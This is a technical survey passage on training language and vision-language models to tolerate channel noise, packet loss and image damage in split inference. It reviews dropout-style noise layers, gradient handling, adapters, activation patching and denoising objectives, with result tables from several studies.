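In split inference, a phone or sensor runs the first layers of a model and a server runs the rest. The device sends the server numbers from inside the network, called activations or hidden states, so the channel damages those numbers instead of the text. To prepare the model, a trainer can insert a simulated channel during training at the point where the model is split.

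*RAC* (2026), a study of compressing such traffic, distinguishes two phases. The device sends hidden states for the whole sequence while the model processes a prompt, then one token's state at a time while the model generates its answer. With 4,096 numbers per token and 16 bits per number, the hidden states for a 1,000-token prompt take up 8.2 megabytes. The same prompt takes about 2 kilobytes as 17-bit token numbers, which ordinary error correction can protect with little overhead. Splitting a language model therefore makes sense mainly when the text must not leave the device or when no single machine can run the whole model. The case for splitting is stronger for images and sound, where an encoder's output can be smaller than the recording.

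### The noise layer

A noise layer has no weights of its own. It sits where the link will be and changes the vector h that passes through. To imitate lost values, it computes

h′ = h·m/(1 − r),

where m is a random list of zeros and ones and r is the chance that an entry is zero. To imitate Gaussian noise, it computes

h′ = h + n,

where the entries of n are random with variance σ². The trainer chooses a signal-to-noise ratio and sets σ² to the mean square of h divided by that ratio.

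Suppose h = (3, 1, 4, 2) and r = 0.5. With the mask (1, 0, 1, 0), the server's layers receive (6, 0, 8, 0), so a unit that adds the four values gets 14 instead of 10. The average over all masks is 10, because each value is doubled half the time and zero otherwise. Without the division, the average would be 5. The division corrects only the average of such sums, so the later layers must still learn to work with individual vectors that are wrong. The mean square of h is 7.5, so Gaussian noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels has variance σ² = 0.75, and one draw might turn h into (3.4, 0.1, 4.9, 1.3).

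The erasure formula is the same as the one for dropout, an older method that switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. *Packet-Loss-Tolerant Split Inference for Delay-Sensitive Deep Learning in Lossy Wireless Networks* (Itahara, Nishio and Yamamoto, 2021) uses dropout to model packet loss. In operation, real losses replace the random mask, and the server divides what it receives by 1 − p, where p is the link's loss rate.

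Packet loss matches dropout only if the values are shuffled. If one packet carries the first two values of h and another the last two, losing a packet always removes the same neighbours together, whereas dropout removes every pair equally often. Itahara and colleagues therefore had the device put the values into packets in random order and the server restore the original order.

Shuffling scatters the losses but doesn't make them independent. If four values are split between two packets and the loss rate is 50%, all four disappear 25% of the time, compared with 6% under dropout. The difference shrinks as the number of packets grows. Itahara and colleagues' image classifier sent up to 131 packets of 500 bytes per image, so at 20% loss the share of missing values typically varied by about 3.5 percentage points. A single token's state of 4,096 numbers fills only 17 such packets, so the share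 would vary by about 10 points. Dropping whole simulated packets of the right size during training could avoid this mismatch between dropout and packet loss.

With Gaussian noise, if the device's layers are also being trained, they can learn to produce larger numbers, which makes the noise relatively weaker. A real transmitter has limited power, so the simulation must hold the average strength of h fixed.

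### How gradients cross the channel

Training adjusts the device's layers using the gradient of the loss with respect to each value they produce. Let g be the gradient at the received vector h′. If the trainer treats added noise as a constant, the gradient at h is also g. With a mask, it is g·m/(1 − r). If g is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) in the example above, the masked channel passes back (1, 0, 1, 0). The two lost values receive no correction in that step, but they will in steps where the mask keeps them.

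In *Agent-Native Task-Oriented Communication with Joint Token Compression Coding and Modulation*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) scale the noise to the current signal-to-noise ratio and then detach it, meaning that the program ignores any dependence of the noise on the signal when it computes gradients.

Rounding needs another solution because its slope is zero almost everywhere. The straight-through estimator, a common choice, computes the loss from the rounded value but passes the gradient back as if no rounding had happened. Suppose a device rounds 2.7 to 3 and sends it as the bits 011, and a flip of the first bit turns them into 111, or 7. The program computes the loss from 7 but treats the 4.3 difference as constant noise added to 2.7. This gradient is only an approximation, since 2.8 would also have rounded to 3. Another option is to add a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 during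 training instead of rounding, which imitates the rounding error and has a usable slope.

If the trainer freezes the device's part and trains only the server's, no gradient has to cross the channel, so the simulation can include any step, such as error-correcting codes or hard decisions about bits. *Semantic-Aware Data-Aided Channel Estimation with Large Language Models for MIMO Systems* (2026) describes this kind of training for Qwen3-8B. The researchers sent text through a simulated radio link at several signal-to-noise ratios and fine-tuned the model to recover the original from the decoded text. Their model corrects text rather than answering questions, but a trainer could pair the same corrupted texts with answers.

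### Early results on small networks

Itahara and colleagues trained a convolutional network to sort the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. When the network was split after the first of its five blocks and 20% of packets were lost at the split, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point from about 90%. Once packet loss exceeded 60%, accuracy fell by more than 10 points in a model trained without dropout, but only slightly in one trained with a dropout rate of 0.4.

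The network had dropout in every block, not just at the split, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of simulating the link. Moderate dropout also helped on a perfect link, where a rate of 0.2 gave the highest accuracy. Splitting the network later made it more tolerant of high loss rates and reduced the data sent over the link from 65.5 to 2.0 kilobytes, but left more computation to the device.

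The practical gain is a fixed delay, because lost packets are not resent. At the assumed 9 megabits per second, sending 131 packets once takes about 58 milliseconds. Resending lost packets raises the average to 73 milliseconds at 20% loss, and some images take longer. *Communication-oriented Model Fine-tuning for Packet-loss Resilient Distributed Inference* (2021) applied dropout to an existing model, which is closer to how a trainer would adapt a language model.

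### Language models that never trained on the channel

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Layer Splitting for Wireless LLM Inference in Edge Computing*, simulated a link between layers of LLaMA2-7B, a 32-layer model. They tested Gaussian noise, fading, and the independent loss of up to 30% of the transmitted values. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability the model gives to each next word, so lower is better. Perplexity was generally higher when the link was placed earlier in the model, both in LLaMA2-7B and in five other models.

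Chen and colleagues trained a separate program to move the split within roughly the first ten layers, rather than training the language model to tolerate noise. The program chose later splits as noise increased. They attribute the harm from early splits to the general features that early layers learn. For Gaussian noise, there could be a simpler reason. Hidden states tend to grow from layer to layer, so noise of a fixed size is weaker relative to a later state. That would not explain the results for lost values, because setting values to zero removes the same share of a large vector as of a small one.

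A channel does more damage when it interrupts every layer. *HALO* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divided each layer among several small computers, which had to exchange results before the next layer could start. It simulated 10% packet loss affecting a quarter of the groups of units in a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B. Random losses lowered accuracy on simple maths problems from 71.6% to 44.4%. Losing only the groups with the largest activations lowered it to 24.4%, while losing those with the smallest left it at 70.0%.

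Ordinary dropout treats every value as equally important, so it gives the average loss rate correctly but poorly represents the rare loss of a few crucial values. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained small predictors to identify the important groups in advance and assign them to devices with reliable links.

Their measurements also show that accepting lost packets is faster than resending them. On eight Raspberry Pi computers running the small model TinyLlama, TCP, which resends lost packets, took 0.90 seconds per token without loss and 3.98 seconds at 5% loss. UDP with a 10-millisecond time limit took 0.79 seconds without loss and 0.93 seconds at 5% loss.

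Gaussian noise between layers can be just as harmful. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Logit-Aware MIMO AirComp*, studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of its many expert subnetworks. They placed the experts at different base stations, whose radio signals add up in the air into the sum the next layer needs. In a controlled replay at 30 decibels, where the noise has a thousandth of the signal's power, the model kept 99.3% of its clean accuracy on GSM8K and 94.8% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

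A closed-loop test, in which errors feed into later steps, gave much worse results. Even with the best method tested, which protects the values that most affect the next token, accuracy on 295 ARC-Challenge questions was 43.7% at 30 decibels and 26.8% at 20 decibels, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that tolerates one noisy step may therefore still fail when noise enters at every layer and every token, and training with a single noise layer would not prepare it for that.

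### Language models trained over a simulated channel

In *R-SFLLM*, Djuhera, Andrei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, while interference damaged the word embeddings. Three clients each ran the embedding layer and sent its output to a server, which ran the rest of the model. The interference came from a hostile transmitter, and the proposed protection suppressed it using the direction of the transmitter's signal. The researchers assumed that gradients returned to the clients undamaged.

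The table shows accuracy, or an F1 score for the task of finding names in text. The error is the mean squared error across the three clients, where transmitted symbols have a variance of one.

| Model and task | No channel | Gaussian noise only | Interference, protected | Interference, unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 91.9% | 91.2% | 92.3% | 50.9% |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 93.2% | 93.8% | 93.0% | 50.9% |
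| BERT, does a sentence answer a question? | 87.9% | 87.8% | 88.0% | 50.5% |
| RoBERTa, same task | 91.5% | 91.0% | 87.1% | 49.5% |
| BERT, finding names (small dataset) | 58.5% | 54.8% | 51.7% | 26.3% |
| RoBERTa, same task | 54.1% | 53.8% | 43.7% | 23.1% |
| Error in decibels | none | −10.5 to −9.8 | −7.9 to −3.4 | 23.3 to 27.1 |

Fine-tuning still works when the noise is mild, but fails when the interference is hundreds of times stronger than the signal. Between these extremes, the result depends on the model and the amount of data.

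Djuhera and colleagues also argue that moderate noise made RoBERTa more robust, citing accuracy that started low and rose over the training rounds. But accuracy normally rises during training. None of the four scenarios takes a model trained without noise and tests it over the noisy link, so the table can't show how much tolerance training with noise added.

Their theory is informative about small errors. If δ is the error in the embeddings e, then for small δ

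|L(e + δ) − L(e)| ≤ ‖∇L(e)‖·‖δ‖ + c‖δ‖²,

where c depends on how quickly the slope of the loss L changes. Djuhera and colleagues then replace the slope ‖∇L(e)‖ with the threshold at which training clips large gradients. That step is doubtful, since clipping limits the size of an update but does not flatten the loss itself.

Losing messages during training is a different and apparently easier problem. *Distributed Training under Packet Loss* (2025) dropped up to 40% of the data exchanged between processors while training LLaMA-2 7B, and perplexity on held-out text rose only from 10.65 to 11.36. A later training step can make up for a lost update, but a model answering a question has no later step to recover a lost activation.

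Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Oriented Multimodal Token Transmission in Resource-Constrained Multiuser Networks*, placed only the encoders on separate devices, which turned text, sound and video into embeddings and sent them through fading and Gaussian noise to a server running Qwen2.5-1.5B. They first trained small layers around the link to restore the text embeddings and to bring sound and video close to the matching text. They then fine-tuned the system with LoRA on questions about musical performances.

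With the longest sequences, accuracy changed by less than 0.5% at signal-to-noise ratios above 3 decibels. With sequences half as long, accuracy was 2.3% higher at high ratios than at low ones, so the extra tokens seem to have provided useful redundancy. The text embeddings had their own bandwidth and power because they tolerate errors less well. The researchers do not give the noise level used in training or compare their system with one trained without a channel. The stable accuracy with the longest sequences could therefore come from the redundancy, the restoring layers, the noise in training or all three.

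Xiao and colleagues go furthest in training the whole path. A transmitter compresses an image's embeddings into a short list of radio symbols, and a receiver expands them again for a language model. In the first stage, the language model stays fixed and processes both the original and the restored embeddings. The loss is

L = Σ iₖ(1 − cos(hₖ, ĥₖ)),

where hₖ and ĥₖ are the average hidden states at layer k for the two versions and iₖ is a chosen weight. This is a consistency loss, and it penalises only those errors that alter the language model's own states. In the second stage, the researchers train the transmitter, the receiver and LoRA matrices in the language model together on the correct answers.

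Xiao and colleagues trained the first stage at varying signal-to-noise ratios and gave the current ratio to the transmitter and receiver as an input, so the system can adjust to the link. They tested it on questions about pictures, using simulated radio paths through Munich. They report higher accuracy than existing methods with less data sent. However, one competing system sent compressed images to a model with frozen weights, so its disadvantage may come partly from the lack of fine-tuning on the questions.

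### When the trained noise level is wrong

Training with a noise layer assumes that the simulated channel resembles the real one. Ninkovic, Vukobratovic and colleagues (2024) tested this most directly in *COMSPLIT*, although they used no language model. They split a small four-layer time-series network after its first layer and sent ten values across the link. The network had to predict Amazon's opening share price from the closing prices of the previous 30 days. They trained each model at one fixed noise level and tested it at many.

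On a perfect link, the models trained with no loss or with 10 to 20% loss had the smallest errors, and the model trained at 50% had the largest. When 70 to 90% of the values were missing, the model trained at 50% did best and the one trained without loss failed badly. A second experiment, on oxygen levels in the Danube, showed the same pattern. Training at 10 to 20% loss worked best when up to 20% of the values were lost, and training at 40 to 50% worked best above 40%.

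For Gaussian noise, Ninkovic and colleagues made half of the values 5 decibels noisier than the rest to imitate brief obstructions. A model trained with the better half at a signal-to-noise ratio of −5 decibels did not improve when the link got better, whereas one trained at 5 decibels did. Overestimating the noise during training therefore leaves the model less precise than a good link would allow.

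They suggest training several models and having the server select one based on the measured link quality. For a language model, this could mean keeping a separate set of LoRA matrices for each range of noise. The alternative is to train one model on random noise levels, as Xiao and colleagues did in their first stage. Comparing the two approaches on the same language model would be useful.

Ninkovic and colleagues added a second output on the device, which made a rougher prediction without using the link. For share prices, this output was the better choice once the link lost more than 40% of values or its signal-to-noise ratio fell below 0 decibels.

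Training can use the wrong kind of noise as well as the wrong level. *DSL-LLaDA* (2026) compares language models that learn to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text. The researchers masked 30% of the tokens and replaced some of the remaining ones with random tokens. When half of the remaining tokens were replaced, models trained only on masks filled 12% of the gaps correctly, compared with 23 to 30% for models also trained on wrong tokens. Further training on masks alone made almost no difference. Training only on erasures thus left these models poorly prepared for substitutions, which can reach a model when a link's checksums miss an error.

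### Adding a module to a closed model

All these training methods need access to the weights of at least part of the model. Okada and Nishio (2026), in *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing*, tried to avoid this by adding a small network S on the device, just before the link. It turns the activations z into

z′ = z + S(z),

and training changes only S. The original layers on both sides stay fixed. If no correction is needed, S can output zeros and leave the model as it was.

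They tested the module on ResNet-18, an image classifier. Without it, accuracy collapsed when more than about half of the values were lost. With it, accuracy stayed above 90% at 75% loss when training and testing used the same kind of loss. The features also became more spread out, so fewer of them were individually crucial. But the original model scored only 89.4% on all ten classes with no loss, so the result above 90% presumably reflects an easier test with five classes, to which the module had also adapted.

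The results for Gaussian noise are easier to interpret because they cover all ten classes. At a noise standard deviation of 1.5, the original model scored about 35% and the adapted one scored more than 84%. But the formula doesn't limit the size of z′, so the module may have succeeded partly by sending larger values, which would take more power on a real radio link.

The method also needs the provider's cooperation, even though the model is called "closed". During training, the server has to calculate the gradient at the activations it received and send it back to the device. Commercial language models usually accept text or images and return only an answer, so a user couldn't insert activations or obtain that gradient. The module suits a provider that wants to keep its weights secret but is willing to support split inference.

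## Vision-language models: damage to images and visual tokens, and tuning against it

A picture goes through more steps than a text prompt before a language model reads it, and several of them can introduce damage. Poor light, blur and sensor noise alter the pixels before the vision encoder runs. Bit errors and lost packets can corrupt the compressed image file on its way to a server, or the visual tokens if the device runs the encoder itself and sends the result. Most of the evidence concerns damaged pixels, which usually come from cameras rather than radio links.

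### Pixels, files and visual tokens

Damaged pixels still form a valid picture, so the encoder processes them as usual but produces shifted features. In *Robust Vision-Language Models via Manifold-Adversarial Adapters*, a talk for ICML 2026, Li, Xiao and colleagues found that as they corrupted photographs more strongly, the features moved further from their clean values and the model's scores fell. In one example, a model asked about the weather answered "sunny" for the original photo and "rainy" for the damaged one.

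A single flipped bit can ruin a compressed image file, so the sender adds an error-correcting code. If the code corrects all the errors, the model gets exactly the picture that the sender compressed, but if it fails, much of the picture may be lost at once.

Visual tokens can take up far more space than an image file. LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open model, turns each picture into 576 visual tokens. At 4,096 numbers per token and 16 bits per number, they take up 4.7 megabytes, while 576 discrete codes of 14 bits take up about 1 kilobyte. The larger version probably contains a lot of redundancy, which should help it survive scattered losses. Itahara and colleagues found that a split image classifier coped well with moderate packet loss, which is consistent with this. But the classifier only had to sort small photos into ten classes, which needs little detail, while answering a question about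 one number in a chart may depend on a handful of tokens.

### Continuous embeddings and discrete codes

A small error in a continuous embedding stays small, at least until the language model processes it. A tokenizer with a codebook replaces each feature with the nearest codebook entry, which can remove an error or magnify it. Suppose two entries lie at 0 and 1. Noise of 0.1 moves one feature from 0.2 to 0.3, and the tokenizer still picks 0, so the noise has no effect. The same noise moves another feature from 0.45 to 0.55, and the tokenizer picks 1 instead of 0. A continuous embedding would be off by 0.1 in both cases.

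This happens only if the noise arrives before the tokenizer picks a code. Once it has picked one, the sender can transmit the code as a few bits and protect them like any other data. If an error still gets through, the receiver gets a valid but wrong code, as with text tokens.

In *Where Hallucinations Live*, Hegde, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how noise on visual tokens spreads through 25 models, mainly to understand why models with codebooks so often report objects that are not in the picture. They added Gaussian noise to the visual embeddings, setting its strength for each model to aim for a cosine similarity of about 0.5 between noisy and clean embeddings. In high dimensions, that similarity means the noise has about three times the power of the embedding, or a signal-to-noise ratio of −4.8 decibels.

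They then measured how far the noise moved the model's internal state at each layer, as a fraction of the clean state's length. A value of 1 means the shift is as large as the clean state.

| Model | Visual input | Largest shift, first 8 layers | Largest shift, layer 12 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| VILA-U | Codebook | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Chameleon | Codebook | 0.64 | 7.27 |
| Emu3 | Codebook | 0.44 | 0.22 |
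| Show-o | Codebook | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| LLaVA-1.6, retrained projector | Codebook | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| LLaVA-1.6, retrained projector | Continuous | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The last two rows are the most informative because Hegde and colleagues kept the vision encoder and language model fixed and trained only the projector between them, using the same data and number of steps. With a codebook in the projector, noise produced a shift six times as large in the early layers, and ten times as large in the later ones, as without one. A codebook does not always have this effect, as the results for Emu3 and Show-o demonstrate.

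However, the experiment provides little evidence about lost accuracy, because both retrained models answered yes-or-no questions about objects at close to the 50% expected from guessing (53% with the codebook and 50% without), even on clean pictures. The codebook version also received somewhat stronger noise (a cosine of 0.40, compared with 0.49). And since the noise was added after the codebook, it did not make the tokenizer pick any wrong codes. A separate check covered nine released models with codebooks. In eight of them, the noisy embedding was always closer to another picture's code than to its own, which is unsurprising at this noise level.

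The effects of other kinds of damage varied more. Setting half of the visual tokens to zero raised the early shift from 0.93 to 1.08 in VILA-U and from 0.64 to 2.25 in Chameleon. Shuffling the tokens barely changed the internal state, although a question about where something is presumably needs the right order. Blurring the image caused a large early shift only in Chameleon. For a system that sends visual tokens to such models, losing tokens may therefore be more harmful than receiving them out of order.

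Hegde and colleagues also removed the output of the first attention layer in VILA-U. On clean photos, the share of objects mentioned in the captions that were not in the photo fell from 10.3% to 7.1%, but the captions also mentioned fewer of the objects that were there (51.6%, down from 58.5%). The researchers did not test whether the change helps with damaged images.

### How many answers damaged pixels cost

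*Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (Parikh, Fein-Ashley and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed figures on damaged pixels. The researchers applied noise, blur, weather effects such as fog, and digital damage such as compression to the images in 11 tests. The table gives scores at the heaviest damage level for two models with ordinary training. Before testing Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the researchers trained it further on the same 665,000 examples used for LLaVA-1.5.

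| Test | LLaVA-1.5, clean | Noise | Blur | Qwen2.5-VL, clean | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (VQAv2) | 76.7 | 69.4 | 67.8 | 82.2 | 58.8 | 65.7 |
| Objects and relations (GQA) | 61.9 | 57.4 | 56.4 | 60.2 | 47.3 | 51.1 |
| Is an object present? (POPE) | 87.0 | 80.7 | 77.8 | 87.2 | 72.9 | 75.7 |
| Science questions (SQA) | 69.5 | 68.2 | 67.8 | 87.3 | 77.3 | 77.4 |
| Text in photos (TextVQA) | 46.1 | 35.0 | 24.8 | 81.8 | 34.1 | 33.9 |
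| Reading text (OCRBench) | 31.4 | 15.8 | 12.5 | 82.3 | 31.7 | 19.9 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 18.1 | 13.2 | 12.4 | 83.0 | 23.4 | 22.7 |

Scores fall most on charts and on text within images. Qwen2.5-VL lost about 60 points on charts with either noise or blur, but only 20 with weather effects (62.9). A chart label is small and usually appears once, so if it is corrupted, nothing else in the picture can replace it, much as with a number in a maths problem. Scores on science questions fell little, perhaps because a model can often answer them from the text alone.

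High accuracy on clean images again does not predict tolerance to noise. At reading text in photos, Qwen2.5-VL was 36 points ahead of LLaVA-1.5 on clean pictures and one point behind on noisy ones. On general questions, it was 5.5 points ahead with clean pictures and 10.6 behind with noisy ones. This may be partly because LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every picture to 336 by 336 pixels, which averages away some of the noise along with small text. The two models date from 2023 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

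Vision-language models can still answer many questions about whole scenes when the images are badly damaged. For *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for levels of blur, noise and darkness that would each lower accuracy by 15 points. They tested seven models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B, and used only the upper half of an eight-step severity scale. In 10 of 57 combinations of model, test and damage, accuracy still fell by less than 15 points.

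Damaging the question can affect a model differently from damaging the image. In *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning*, Ryan, Ip and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 256 million to 8 billion parameters on GQA. They either added noise to the pixels or inserted, deleted and replaced random characters in the question, at five levels each. Accuracy was occasionally higher with mild pixel noise than with clean images, while some models struggled with damaged questions. A GQA question has only a few words, and losing one can obscure its meaning, whereas hundreds of visual tokens describe the scene. But the pixel and character noise levels have no common unit, so the experiment cannot establish that text is the weaker input in general.

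### Pictures sent over a fading link

The end-to-end simulation in *Token Communication for Multimodal Large Language Model* (Ying, Qin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a phone sending a photo to a model on a server. A neural network on the device compresses the picture into numbers, rounds them and packs them with arithmetic coding. The device then adds a low-density parity-check code, the kind of error-correcting code that 5G uses for data, and sends the result over a link with Rayleigh fading. The receiver, which is given the exact fading values, decodes the bits, rebuilds the picture and passes it to a vision-language model.

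They allowed 0.03 radio symbols for each colour value in the picture. For a 256 by 256 colour picture, that is about 5,900 symbols. How many bits of picture these can carry depends on the link:

bits of picture = symbols × bits per symbol × share of bits that are not redundant.

On a good link, a sender might put 4 bits on each symbol and use half of them for error correction. The 5,900 symbols then carry 11,800 bits of image data, or 0.18 per pixel. On a poor link, it might put 2 bits on each symbol and use two thirds of them for error correction, which leaves 3,900 bits, or 0.06 per pixel. The model therefore gets a coarser picture as the link gets worse, even if the code corrects every error.

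Ying and colleagues found that scores on MME, a collection of yes-or-no questions about pictures, fell with the signal-to-noise ratio for every scheme they compared, with severe losses at the lowest ratios. They attribute this to the cliff effect: below a certain signal quality, the code can no longer correct the errors, and arithmetic decoding then turns them into a ruined picture. Fading makes this worse, because under Rayleigh fading the received power drops to a tenth of its average or less about 9.5% of the time. With compressed files, scores should therefore decline slowly as the pictures get coarser and then drop suddenly, unlike the steady loss that mild pixel noise causes.

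The paper's main contribution is a small trained network, called an adapter, that makes better use of the bits that arrive. It converts the decoded numbers directly into visual tokens, multiplies them by 0.1 and adds them to the tokens of the rebuilt picture before the third block of the vision encoder. The adapter first learns to bring the combined tokens close to those of the uncompressed picture, and then also to match the encoder's output with the name of the object in the picture. With the adapter, the model reached the same scores using 45% fewer bits on MME, 32% fewer on POPE and 12% fewer on SeedBench, a general picture test. The adapter has 18 million parameters and added only about 2 milliseconds to a processing time of 193 milliseconds.

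Ying and colleagues trained the adapter only on compression losses, not channel errors. It scored higher than the other schemes at every signal-to-noise ratio, but it did not remove the cliff. An adapter trained at one compression level did clearly worse at others. One trained on randomly chosen levels, and given the level in use, did about as well as a separate adapter for each level. In the results on noise layers, too, a fixed training level suited only part of the range.

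A compressor that uses discrete codes did better than the ordinary one on POPE and SeedBench, but it had difficulty reproducing text in pictures, which hurt it on MME. Discrete codes are attractive for transmission because they are compact, but much of that saving comes from leaving out detail that a question may depend on.

### Pasting clean tokens into a damaged run

Bhutani and colleagues asked which visual tokens they would have to restore for a model to answer correctly again. They used activation patching, as Garg and Beck did for text, and copied the internal states of some visual tokens from a run on the clean photo into a run on the damaged one. They included only photos that the model got right when clean and wrong when damaged.

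To decide which tokens to restore first, they estimated how much each one would help:

r = (h_clean − h_damaged) · ∇ log p,

where h is the token's vector and ∇ log p is the slope of the log-probability of the answer that the model gave for the clean photo. Suppose that restoring a token changes two of its entries by 0.2 and −0.1, and that the slopes are 3 and 1. The estimated gain is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. This is a straight-line forecast, so it can be wrong when the damage is large.

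They then counted how many tokens they had to restore in the vision encoder to recover half as many answers as restoring all of them would. The last two columns of the table give the language model layer at which restoring all the visual tokens loses half its effect, and the total number of layers.

| Model | Best-ranked tokens needed | Random tokens needed | Repair stops at layer | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
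| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.6 | 126.5 | 10.0 | 32 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 12.2 | 150.6 | 14.1 | 28 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 13.4 | 199.9 | 17.4 | 36 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.6 | 89.4 | 13.0 | 32 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 22.2 | 53.1 | 26.4 | 48 |
| Idefics3-8B | – | – | 10.6 | 32 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | – | – | 15.6 | 40 |

Gemma 4 has no vision encoder, so its token counts come from an early layer of the language model. The decimals are interpolated between measurements.

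A few tokens evidently contain most of the information needed to answer. In LLaVA-1.5, about 15 of 576 tokens were enough to restore half of the repairable answers. In models with a connector that merges neighbouring tokens after the encoder, the number fell to between 3.5 and 5.4. The choice of ranking matters less than the contrast with random selection suggests, because ranking tokens only by the size of the slope worked slightly better in two of the four models with an encoder.

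The full set for each model with an encoder had 745 combinations of photo and damage, and restoring every token repaired 13.7 to 19.7% of them. Most of the others had nothing to repair, because the model had answered correctly despite the damage or had also been wrong on the clean photo. Restoring the 16 best-ranked tokens repaired 24 to 47% of the repairable cases, but only 3.6 to 8.1% of the full set.

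Protecting only those tokens on a poor link would be difficult, because the ranking requires the clean photo, the damaged photo and the clean answer, and neither end of the link has all three. A sender could simulate typical damage and rank the tokens in advance, but which tokens need protection also depends on the question.

The position of the useful information changes with depth. At the first layer tested, restoring the visual tokens recovered 92 to 100% of the answers, while restoring the text tokens that follow the picture recovered 1 to 3%. At the last layer tested, restoring the visual tokens recovered at most 2%, and restoring the text tokens recovered nearly all of them. Between these layers, the language model copies the relevant information from the picture into the positions of the question, along with any damage. For 1.3 to 4.4 layers, depending on the model, restoring either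 group alone was enough. Garg and Beck saw a similar movement from damaged words to the output position.

Within each model, the layer at which repair stopped varied little with the kind of damage, by at most 1.4 layers between blur, noise and darkness. The task usually made little difference either, except for Gemma 4, where repair stopped at layer 22.4 on GQA and 26.4 on MMBench, a multiple-choice test. Bhutani and colleagues also estimated the layer without using damaged photos. They replaced the visual tokens of clean photos with those of a plain grey picture, and noted the layer from which half of the picture-dependent answers survived. They used this to predict where repair would stop in a model they had left out, with an average error of 1.5 layers, compared with 3.7 when they assumed the same relative depth for all models.

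The experiment also shows that judging a model by a probe can mislead, because the probe can read information the model no longer uses. In the deepest layer tested, a linear probe on the visual tokens of damaged photos kept 79 to 89% of its accuracy on clean photos, but restoring those tokens at that layer repaired at most about 1% of the answers.

All of this rests on artificial damage and multiple-choice questions. A real dark photograph has no clean twin to take tokens from.

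### Why pulling features towards clean ones did not suffice

Li and colleagues tried to train the encoder to undo the feature shifts caused by damage, using 75,000 pairs of clean and damaged pictures. The only objective was to reduce the mean squared distance between the features of the two versions. They tested full fine-tuning, LoRA and two kinds of small added networks. Every variant reduced the distance but made the model's answers worse. Full fine-tuning and LoRA, which change how the encoder treats all pictures, could do severe harm.

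Their explanation is that the corrected features were closer to the clean ones but no longer looked like features of any real picture, so the language model could not interpret them. Minimising squared distance encourages this. Suppose a blurred patch is equally likely to have come from a clean patch with the feature 1 or one with the feature −1. Guessing 1 gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, or 2 on average, while guessing 0 always gives an error of 1. Training therefore favours 0, even though no clean patch has that feature.

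Li and colleagues added a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell clean features from corrected ones. The modules that correct the features then minimise

L = L_distill + λ L_adv,

where the first term pulls each damaged feature towards its clean version and the second penalises corrections that the discriminator can recognise. In the example, a discriminator would quickly learn that 0 never occurs in clean pictures, and so push the correction towards 1 or −1. It may still pick the wrong one.

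The modules are in every block of the vision encoder and add a small correction to its tokens. The correction starts at zero, and the rest of the model stays frozen. The training images included photographs, web images and pages of text. Some were damaged all over and others only on single objects, since real dirt or glare rarely covers everything evenly.

The score on the damaged pictures of R-Bench, a test of robustness to real-world corruption, rose only slightly, from 58.79 to 59.39. Li and colleagues report that the modules preserved performance on undamaged pictures and general tests, and added only 17 milliseconds per picture. Measures of how closely the corrected features matched the overall distribution of clean ones also improved, whereas they had worsened when the squared distance was the only objective. This improvement is better evidence for the explanation than the 0.6-point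 gain on R-Bench.

They also tried cleaning up the picture with a separate restoration program first. This lowered scores across several tests and took nearly a second per picture, about five times as long as the model alone. Bhutani and colleagues got an apparently opposite result. Restormer, a program that removes noise from photos, repaired 57% of the answers that noise had spoilt in LLaVA-1.5 and 70% in Qwen2-VL. But they counted only answers that noise had spoilt and that clean tokens could repair, so they left out any correct answers that Restormer may have spoilt. A score on a whole test would include those.

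### Training on noisy visual tokens

Parikh and colleagues damage the visual tokens themselves during training, after the projector. In each picture they pick about 10% of the tokens and mix them with Gaussian noise ε,

z′ = (1 − τ)z + τε,

where τ is a random number between 0 and 0.15. They replace another 2% with a learned mask marker. For the 576 tokens of LLaVA-1.5, that makes about 58 noisy tokens and 12 missing ones. The important parts of the picture mostly get noise and the unimportant parts mostly get masks, because the language model reads the tokens in order and cannot look ahead to fill a gap. The model also receives a rough indication of how noisy each token is.

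The model must still answer the question correctly. In addition, a small decoder reads the internal states of the damaged tokens halfway through the language model and tries to recover the clean features of the vision encoder. The full objective is

L = L_answer + λ₁L_recover + λ₂L_relations + λ₃L_contrast.

The recovery loss is the squared distance between the recovered and clean features, both scaled to length 1, which equals 2(1 − cosine). The relations loss penalizes recovered patches for resembling one another more or less than the clean patches do. The contrast loss pushes each recovered patch to match its own original more closely than it matches the other patches in the picture. The decoder and the noise are not needed after training, so answers take no longer than before.

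Parikh and colleagues tested with damaged pixels, a kind of damage not used in training. Scores improved for both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL on all 11 tests and with all four families of damage. The table shows average scores at the heaviest damage level across the ten tests scored from 0 to 100.

| Model | Training | Clean | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Ordinary | 52.5 | 45.9 | 43.8 |
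| LLaVA-1.5 | With noisy tokens | 53.4 | 48.2 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Ordinary | 75.9 | 49.1 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | With noisy tokens | 77.7 | 52.0 | 51.9 |

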